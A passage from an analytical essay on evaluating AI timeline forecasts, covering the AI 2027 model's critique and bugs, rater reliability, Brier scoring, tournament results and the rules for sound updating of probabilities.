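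The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend that METR had measured. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. If that pace held, then after *t* months

horizon = 15 minutes × 2^(*t* ÷ 4.5)

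This is exponential growth. Lifland gave it a 45% chance, and gave another 45% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the last 10% to a slowing curve. On the faster curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

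As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028.

The model also requires an estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would have. Lifland's middle estimate was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was six weeks. Their write-up gives both estimates and the reasons for them, as the second check requires, but the estimates also show how little anyone knew about this number. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of working time takes about 16.3 doublings, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much less time each doubling takes than the one before.

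| Shortening per doubling | Date of ten-year horizon | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | April 2031 | Never |
| 5% | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% (the model's figure) | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 15% | July 2027 | September 2027 |

These dates leave out the model's other adjustments, most importantly the one for AI speeding up AI research. With that included and every input at Lifland's middle value, the model gave January 2027 on the faster curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. Nobody had measured the 10%, and changing it from 5% to 15% moves the date by almost two years. The original model treated the figure as certain, so its published range of dates left out this uncertainty.

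The second method, which the group preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added estimates of how many months AI would need to close the remaining gaps, such as working with very large programs or without feedback. Many of those estimates had little data behind them.

The write-up handles dissent well by reporting separate forecasts from Lifland, Jurkovic and a group of professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch. Their median dates under the second method were 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively, or 2030, 2028 and 2033 after allowing for things outside the models. Readers who opened the supplement could see that the forecasters disagreed by about five years. The story was set in 2027, though a footnote on the website said that Kokotajlo's median was by then 2028.

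### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long critique of the model. The most basic complaint was that the faster curve had little support. The model's write-up gave a few short arguments for it, but the one about companies releasing their models sooner after training counted, if anything, against it. AI Futures Project agreed in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that this argument was flawed and that the rest were underdeveloped.

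Titotal also showed that the curve hardly depends on how good AI is today. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would need about 36 more doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take over thirteen years, but on the faster curve they delay the ten-year horizon by only eight months. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should also have a longer doubling time. That fairly answers the thought experiment, but it does not explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last.

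Another test was to run the model backwards and compare it with the past. The code implied that in 2022 AI had been slowing research down, which contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate. The cause was a bug. The model put AI's boost to research at 1.1 times the normal speed in 2025 and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived, and had to fill in the values between. Halfway there, the code gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

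whereas Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the part of the speed above normal:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Fixing this one error delayed the median date by about nine months. The AI Futures Project then made every correction suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of its own. With Lifland's inputs, the median for the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It called such corrections normal in a young field and said 30% was still a substantial probability.

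Some of the text did not match the code either. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and concluded that AI would reach the top level in 2026. The simulation did not use that curve but dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's 80% range ran to January 2031. The group replied that the write-up had listed these dates and explained why they differed from the curve, but agreed that the write-up should have been clearer. Titotal made a mistake here too, at first claiming that the write-up left the dates out, but withdrew the claim when the group showed where they were listed.

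A graph that the group had shared widely was a more serious mismatch, because it did not come from the model. Lifland had meant to replace it with a real result but ran out of time. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the group later found that a bug had made the curve steeper still. Meanwhile, two of the scenario's authors had cited new AI results as support for their forecast because the results fell near this curve. The group apologised, but added that the model's typical path was lower than the curve in 2025, so a correct graph would have made the new results look like even stronger evidence for short timelines. Even if that is right, readers could not have known it from the original graph.

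The criticism that applies most widely to other forecasts is that many curves fit the same data. METR's graph had only eleven points. Titotal drew two curves that fit them about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. Six such curves, each with a plausible story behind it, predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive anywhere from within a year to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on its own blog.

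The group kept the faster curve, though. It argued that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that exponential growth can never reach one. It also argued that long tasks mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task should find a two-thousand-year task only a little harder. By December 2025 the group thought it should have given the faster curve more than 45%.

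Titotal made a good objection to the details of the published curve. It implies that within about five weeks, AI would go from doing tasks that take a thousand years of human work to doing tasks that take ten thousand years. This jump has no obvious cause, because the model counted AI's help with research separately and a company's computers and data would hardly change in that time. The argument about infinite horizons shows at most that the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. It could stay close to exponential until AI was nearly superhuman, which the group accepts is conceivable. The forecast for the next few years therefore depends largely on the forecasters' intuition about when growth will become faster than exponential.

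### What the replacement model changed

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both methods. It still uses METR's trend to estimate how capable an AI must be to take over coding, but it models in more detail how companies reach that level. Its median date for a superhuman coder is about five years later than the old model's. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to assuming that AI would help less with research before it could code without people, partly because new ideas get harder to find. It attributes about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that experiments need, and new estimates of other inputs.

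The group was candid that these improvements had changed its views more than the new evidence since April had. The original date therefore failed the third check, because a few reasonable changes, made by people sympathetic to the conclusion, moved it by about five years. The new model is also sensitive to changes in its assumptions. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing the faster curve with an exponential one delayed his date for fully automated coding by five years, to 2034.

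The new document does better on several checks. It says that only some of its inputs rest on data, and a website lets readers substitute their own. Lifland set his personal forecast about a year and a half later than the model's result, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found. Kokotajlo listed evidence that would change his mind. For instance, he would move his forecast earlier if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled.

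By August 2026 the group was criticising its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest version, Kokotajlo puts the current speed at 2 times normal, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects full automation at 20 times. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Readers can redo this calculation with different inputs. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, for example, the date moves to about May 2029.

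Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is some evidence for the forecast, since the methods could have disagreed badly. But it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the rest of the model is the same.

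### Whether a poor model is better than none

Titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected that people were making life decisions because of this one, when it had neither a strong theory behind it nor a good fit to past data. Titotal declined to offer an alternative date and recommended plans that would work however AI develops.

AI Futures Project answered that people cannot avoid making assumptions about AI timelines. Someone who decides to go to law school without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that it is far away. The group thinks that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. It also pointed out that armies play war games about Taiwan without expecting to predict the war. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar position, accepting titotal's technical points but rejecting the conclusion that flawed models should not guide decisions.

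But a model can do more harm than an openly stated hunch, because people may trust it more. One commenter gave the example of "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. It reported much slower growth in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income, and politicians cited it to argue for spending cuts. A finance minister who had only said that he disliked debt would have had less influence. In 2013 other economists found several problems with the paper, including a spreadsheet formula that left out five countries.

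There is a stronger case for publishing a detailed forecast than for believing it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get a thoughtful critique is to post a wrong answer at length and then listen to the feedback, which is roughly what happened with AI 2027. Titotal could find a nine-month error because there was code to search. Nobody could have found such an error if Kokotajlo had simply announced a date. Readers who lose trust in forecasters whenever their published work reveals an error will end up trusting those who don't show their reasoning.

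The public, however, saw the model long before the corrections. Nearly a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. In June 2025 Lifland was reluctant to add a warning that the model relied on guesses, because he thought it might lead some readers to dismiss something informative. He wrote that this reluctance might be motivated reasoning. The group added the warning in December.

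Readers should probably treat such a model as one of several and give it little weight where its result depends on a guess. The original model was a reason to take 2027 seriously, but a poor reason to favor 2027 over 2030. Readers who made irreversible plans for 2027 were relying on precision the model did not have.

### How well raters agree

Titotal and the AI Futures Project looked at the same code and agreed about most of the bugs, but titotal called the model bad and the AI Futures Project called it among the best available. Checklists are supposed to narrow such disagreements. In "Better Together" (2019), Marcoci and colleagues tested whether ICD 203, the American intelligence standards, does this. Fifteen raters used a scoring guide based on the standards to judge the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters were trained and had practised scoring to a common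 standard, but a single rater's scores were still unreliable. Averages over groups of raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended at least three raters per report and warned that real problems would be harder to judge than the invented ones.

A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

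*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one rater's reliability is 0.4, three raters together reach 0.67 and fifteen reach 0.91. One reader's judgment that a forecast is "rigorous" or "shoddy" may therefore reflect the reader as much as the forecast.

High reliability means only that another group of raters would give similar scores. The scores could still be wrong if all the raters were impressed by the same irrelevant things, such as length or attractive charts. Experts may also notice faults that other raters miss, and averaging would then dilute the experts' judgment. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) raises questions about the agencies' official scale, including how it treats expertise. He notes that the document describing the scale does not appear to be public. One of the nine tradecraft standards is that judgments be accurate, which nobody can confirm just by reading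 a report about the future.

Extra reviewers also help only if they examine the part of the work in question. The scenario's authors said hundreds of people had reviewed it. Lifland later explained that the team had sent the timelines model to reviewers of the later drafts, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The few forecasters who reviewed the model mostly estimated its inputs, and nobody raised titotal's main criticisms. The number of reviewers, though accurate, was therefore hardly any evidence about the model.

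### Which process a forecast belongs to

Even if people agreed completely about how someone made a forecast, a philosophical problem would remain. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, as good eyesight does and wishful thinking doesn't. Soundness, as defined earlier, is a similar idea.

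The difficulty is in saying which process produced a particular belief. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman illustrate this in "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998) with a man called Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. He has used vision, but he has also classified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and formed a belief through a window in the afternoon. These descriptions are all true, but each covers a different set of beliefs with a different rate of success. Goldman's theory can't be used to judge Smith's belief until someone chooses a description, and Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had found a principled way to choose.

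The AI 2027 forecast can also be described accurately in different ways. Supporters can call it an extrapolation of a measured trend or a prediction by people with good forecasting records, while critics can call it a simulation with guessed inputs or a warning from people who fear AI. AI Futures Project argues that extrapolating trends has probably had a better record than intuition alone, which favours using a model. In the same document, Kokotajlo says that his successful 2021 forecast rested almost entirely on intuition, so his record may be evidence for his judgment but not for his model.

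Describing the forecast more narrowly does not necessarily help. The narrowest description, "the forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025", covers a single case, so its success rate is unknown until that forecast succeeds or fails. A broad one, such as "predictions about technology", covers many cases, but most have little in common with this one. Statisticians would look for a category in between, defined by features that have affected accuracy in the past. This works for weather forecasts because there are thousands of them to compare. Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their dates, so there is little data to show which features matter.

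A reader can reduce the problem of how to categorize a forecast by choosing a category before knowing whether it makes the forecast look good, and by trying several. If the forecast looks unreliable under every reasonable category, it hardly matters which one the reader chooses. Some faults can also be identified without a category. For example, code that gives 3.06 when its writer meant 1.87 is wrong whether the reader calls the forecast an extrapolation or a guess. Checking the reasoning is therefore much better for finding faults than for showing that a forecast without obvious faults is reliable.

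### Rigour for show

Forecasters who know what readers look for can supply it. Suppose a forecaster wants to announce 2027. She can choose 15% from the table of growth curves, cite the recent speed-up in METR's trend, publish her code and list her uncertainties. Another forecaster who wants 2031 can do the same with steady growth and the longer trend. If a model has three uncertain inputs with three defensible values each, it has 27 possible results, and a forecaster can try them all and publish the one she likes, with a source for every input and text that matches the code.

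Tests of robustness can mislead in the same way, even when nobody intends it, because they only show how much a result changes within the range someone chose to test. Lifland and Jurkovic reported that their RE-Bench date changed little when they varied the highest score AI could reach. They had set this ceiling at about 2 and tried values close to it, and a change of 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. Titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the 1.5 that the method required. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons to think that higher scores were possible, so their range was defensible.

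It also matters whether the calculation came before the conclusion. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the group wrote its scenario because it knew of no good ones that played events all the way through. Kokotajlo has recalled that they first set the story in 2027 because that was his median date at the time, based on general arguments and a very crude version of the later model. Further modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but the group kept the story in 2027 because rewriting it would have taken a long time and 2027 still seemed plausible to them. Lifland estimated that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

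So the model was mainly a check on a date the group already had in mind. That is a legitimate use of a model, and it did change Kokotajlo's view. But a reader who assumed the charts had produced the date would have overestimated their role. The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that demands for transparency can lead people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. A forecaster who trusts her intuition but expects readers to demand equations has a motive to do this.

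Some procedures are harder to fake because they limit the forecaster's choices in advance. Before the replacement model came out, Lifland estimated how much easier each successive doubling of task length gets, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. One comparison implied that each doubling should take about 7% less time than the last, and another implied 30%. He settled on 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data poorly, although 30% would have given an earlier date. Readers have only his word that he made the estimates blind. A forecaster who wanted to prove it could give her estimates to an outsider before running the model and let the outsider publish the results, whatever they were.

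## Scoring forecasts by their results and revisions

An outsider who cannot judge a forecaster's reasoning can wait to see how her forecasts turn out. One hit or miss shows little, so the outsider needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. When the outcomes are still years away, the outsider can also look at how she changes her probabilities as news comes in.

### The Brier score

The most common rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each possible answer to a question, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if that answer came true or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of the squares. On a yes-or-no question, someone who said 70% scores

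(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

if the event happens, and 0.98 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who claimed certainty scores 0 if she was right and 2 if she was wrong, and one who says 50% always scores 0.5. Some writers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.

Squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but says *q*, she should expect a score of

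2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)²

Her forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she says what she believes. If she believes 70%, she should expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70%, 0.50 for saying 90% and 0.60 for saying 100%. If the score were instead the unsquared distance between her probability and the outcome, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

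Forecasters can lose the incentive to be honest when only the winner gets a prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contest about American politics before an evenly matched election. If a contestant picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate had already won, she will do terribly half the time, but she is much more likely to come first than someone who gives honest probabilities. Someone who answers every question about AI as if progress were about to speed up is making the same gamble, so a forecaster may top a ranking through luck.

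### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. One forecaster says 70% every time, and a rival who knows nothing about them says 50%. She will average 0.42 and he will average 0.50, so she is better by 0.08. On a single question, luck matters far more than this. She beats him by 0.32 when the event happens and loses by 0.48 when it does not, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

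0.80 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.367

Averaging over *n* independent questions divides this by √*n*, which gives the standard error, the typical amount by which luck will distort the average. Statisticians often want a gap to be at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. The gap of 0.08 reaches that size when

*n* = (2 × 0.367 ÷ 0.08)² ≈ 84

After ten questions, the better forecaster has a 65% chance of being ahead, a 20% chance of being tied and a 15% chance of being behind. Real rivals are usually closer in skill than these two. If the rival said 60% instead of 50%, it would take 336 questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach two standard errors.

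The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI often aren't, because one new training method can raise scores on many tests at once. If the differences between two forecasters' scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.2, then 84 questions are worth only

84 ÷ (1 + 83 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8

independent ones. Adding more questions of this kind would never raise the figure above five.

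A single arrival date doesn't provide enough data to score forecasters either. Splitting "When will AGI arrive?" into separate questions about whether it will arrive by 2028, by 2029 and so on doesn't help, because the same event would answer all of them. If AGI arrives in 2031, the people who named that year will look brilliant, even though a few of the hundreds of people making forecasts would have picked it by chance.

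### What short-range questions about AI have shown

Forecasters therefore have to build their records on smaller questions that have answers within a few years. The largest early set of such questions about AI came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

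Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The institute looked up how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

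If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts get 1.67. Both are close to the worst possible score of 2. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5.

The experts may have forecast AI better because they knew more about it, or experts may just tend to expect a lot from their own technology, which happened to be right for AI. They also expected more than the superforecasters from green technology, and there they were further from the truth. In 2024, machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Four related questions about AI are too few to tell which explanation is right.

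Other evidence also suggests that superforecasters were slow to see how fast AI was improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated AI's progress on tests the most. Predictions by Steinhardt and by the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the most accurate. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

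People who already expected fast progress made better forecasts about tests, though not about everything. Epoch AI compared the median survey forecasts of 421 such people with the 2025 results.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
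| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

AI revenue was the biggest surprise. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Some of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, though their forecasts would still have been far too low with a correct one. The respondents were enthusiastic about AI as a group, yet they underestimated how much people would pay for it. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

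The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.515, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude that the group was bad at forecasting these changes.

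By 2026, forecasters on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, were raising their expectations for AI. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 is the technology of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They may still have been too cautious, because before the second survey closed, AI could already handle tasks almost as long as they had expected for the end of 2026.

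LEAP's longer-range questions are harder to interpret because the institute wanted to be able to score them. For example, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when AGI would exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for presenting answers to another such question as if they were direct probabilities of AI progress. Respondents may have been expressing doubts about the panel as well as about AI. The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings were unaffected.

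Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. A reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done fairly well. Todd also included his own March 2025 forecast, which critics had called hype but which turned out too slow.

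This seems to contradict Jessica Taylor's finding that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. But she graded striking public predictions, whereas everyone surveyed answers the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a date. Anyone assessing whether forecasters in general are too early or too late should therefore first check how the forecasts were chosen.

### Grading a scenario

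"AI 2027" is a story that makes many checkable predictions but gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo instead measured the pace of progress by comparing how much each quantity in the scenario had changed with how much it was predicted to change. Their headline figure, about 65% of the predicted pace, came from averaging categories of prediction, such as test scores and revenue. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the 65% figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central.

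Lifland and Kokotajlo reported misses in both directions. Scores on SWE-Bench rose more slowly than the story predicted. They also estimated that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the story. But the story's description of AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable held up well.

The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres. On the quantity that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, the group had put progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. This was a good criticism of the average, but by November METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research more than the story had predicted.

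In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to 70–90%, partly because they no longer graded the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been too optimistic about SWE-Bench. They also reported new misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the story said it would by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had hardly moved on the survey measure they had chosen.

Even a pace of 65% would not have shown the group's forecasts were bad. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten, whose writer had worked on it, described it as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. If that was accurate, the group thought there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly than in the story. Critics who treated every delay as a failed prediction were judging the group by a date that most of its members had not expected.

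### Whether short-range skill carries over

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular contests on questions six to 24 months ahead, partly to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. The contests would be very useful for this if skill at short-range forecasting predicted skill at long-range forecasting, but so far there is little evidence on whether it does.

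In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views about the risks of the next 80 years. Listening only to the most accurate people would therefore leave a reader with about the same range of opinions as before. Those people may still be better at long-range forecasting, but nobody knows the long-range answers yet. The 38 short-range questions may also have rewarded the wrong skill. Many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. A person can do well on such questions by expecting little to happen, but that habit would mislead them if AI is about to cause large changes.

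Epoch AI's survey similarly found that people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected this later. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores while their timelines differ by decades, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about whether rising benchmark scores bring AI close to doing real jobs. Questions about benchmarks can't settle that, so a forecasting contest would also need questions about AI's effects on work and the economy.

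The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert gave it 9%, though only five experts answered. If he has not said so, the superforecasters' Brier score will be better by only 0.016. If he has, the experts' score will be better by about 0.30. The first result would hardly distinguish a 1% forecast from a 9% one, although many people will probably treat it as a victory for the superforecasters.

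AI systems may provide a better test of how far skill carries over from one kind of forecast to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and they can answer as many as anyone asks. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", so their skill did not automatically carry over to a closely related kind of forecast.

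In principle, a researcher could score long-range forecasts without waiting decades by giving an AI only information from 2005 and asking it about 2025, but it is hard to keep later knowledge out. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" on a search engine restricted to pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

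### How sound probabilities change

Readers can test a forecaster's revisions before the outcome is known. If she gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 but is sure that next month's news will persuade her to say 50%, she already has a reason to say 50%. A forecaster whose probabilities are sound can expect to revise them, but she can't expect them to rise or fall on average. This holds only if the event and its deadline stay fixed.

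The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this idea to work out how much a sound forecaster should move. In a 2021 paper, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, they square each change in her probability and add up the squares until the answer is known. If she starts at *p*, the expected total is

*p*(1 − *p*)

The proof is short. Since no change is predictable from earlier ones, the squares of the separate changes add up, on average, to the square of the whole change from start to finish. The whole change is from *p* to 1 with probability *p*, or from *p* to 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so its average square is

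*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

For the forecaster who starts at 40%, this is 0.24. Suppose she knows an experiment next year will move her to 70% if it succeeds and 20% if it fails. For her average forecast to stay at 40%, she must think the experiment has a 40% chance of success. Four things can then happen.

| Experiment | Milestone by 2030? | Chance | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
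| Succeeds (40% → 70%) | Yes | 28% | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Succeeds (40% → 70%) | No | 12% | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
| Fails (40% → 20%) | Yes | 12% | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| Fails (40% → 20%) | No | 48% | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the four sums average 0.24, as the rule requires. A forecaster who jumps between 40% and 70% with every headline will soon exceed that average. Four such jumps add up to 0.36, even though they return her to her starting forecast. If many forecasters jump back and forth like this, they are probably overreacting to news.

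However, one forecaster's path is weak evidence. The forecaster in the table was sound, yet her total could have been anything from a third of the expected figure to nearly three times as much. The rule alone guarantees only that a sound forecaster's total has at most a one in ten chance of being at least ten times the expected figure. To test a group of forecasters properly, an outsider would need their probabilities on many separate questions.

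A forecaster who ignores all news can also pass the test. According to AI Futures Project, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 since 2001. His total will be zero until the question is settled, when a single jump from 50% to 0% or 100% will bring it to the expected 0.25. The total would be the same whether 25 years of evidence for and against happened to cancel out or he was not revising his forecast.

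### Why median dates follow no such rule

Forecasters usually announce a median date rather than the probability that a fixed event will happen by a fixed deadline. Median dates can drift predictably even when the forecaster reasons perfectly.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods will work and AGI will arrive in 2029, and a 40% chance that they won't and it will arrive in 2049. Her median is 2029. Next year she will find out which is true, and her median will either stay at 2029 or move to 2049. She can therefore expect it to move eight years later on average (40% of 20 years), but she has no reason to change it now. Her mean date is 2037, and she expects no change in it on average, but a forecaster who thinks AGI might never arrive has no mean date to report.

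The median also moves as time passes. If a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is always about six and a half years away. Each year the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecaster has to move her median one year later, even though she has learned nothing surprising. An outsider who sees her do this five years in a row could fairly accuse her of postponing a failed prediction if she had been confident of an early date. But at 10% a year, five years without the milestone are more likely than not.

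### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which the group takes to mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Later updates mostly give dates for the Automated Coder, which fully automates a company's coding. The November 2026 update is mainly about a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary too.

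| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
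| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast almost three years later and then a long way back. Someone who compared the first row with the last and ignored the milestones would see only a move from 2028 to 2027. Some newspapers made a similar mistake about the December 2025 model by comparing the group's most likely year from April with a later median or with a model run that used Lifland's inputs.

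The group gave different kinds of reasons for changing its forecasts, but the changes came mostly from modelling. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date because of corrections to the original model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. He moved it later again in November because of early results from the replacement model. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he was mostly trusting the new model, though it clashed with his intuition.

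The April 2026 revision was mostly a response to new information. AI Futures Project had expected the length of task that AI could handle to double every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5 because of new measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would have to manage, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. An outsider can check the first reason against METR's data, but the second rested on his judgment.

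In August, Lifland and colleagues described their dates as only slightly earlier, though Kokotajlo's had moved by more than half a year. They also said they would now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had already been assuming it. Anyone who had been allowing for a government slowdown would now have to give an earlier date, even without having learned anything about AI.

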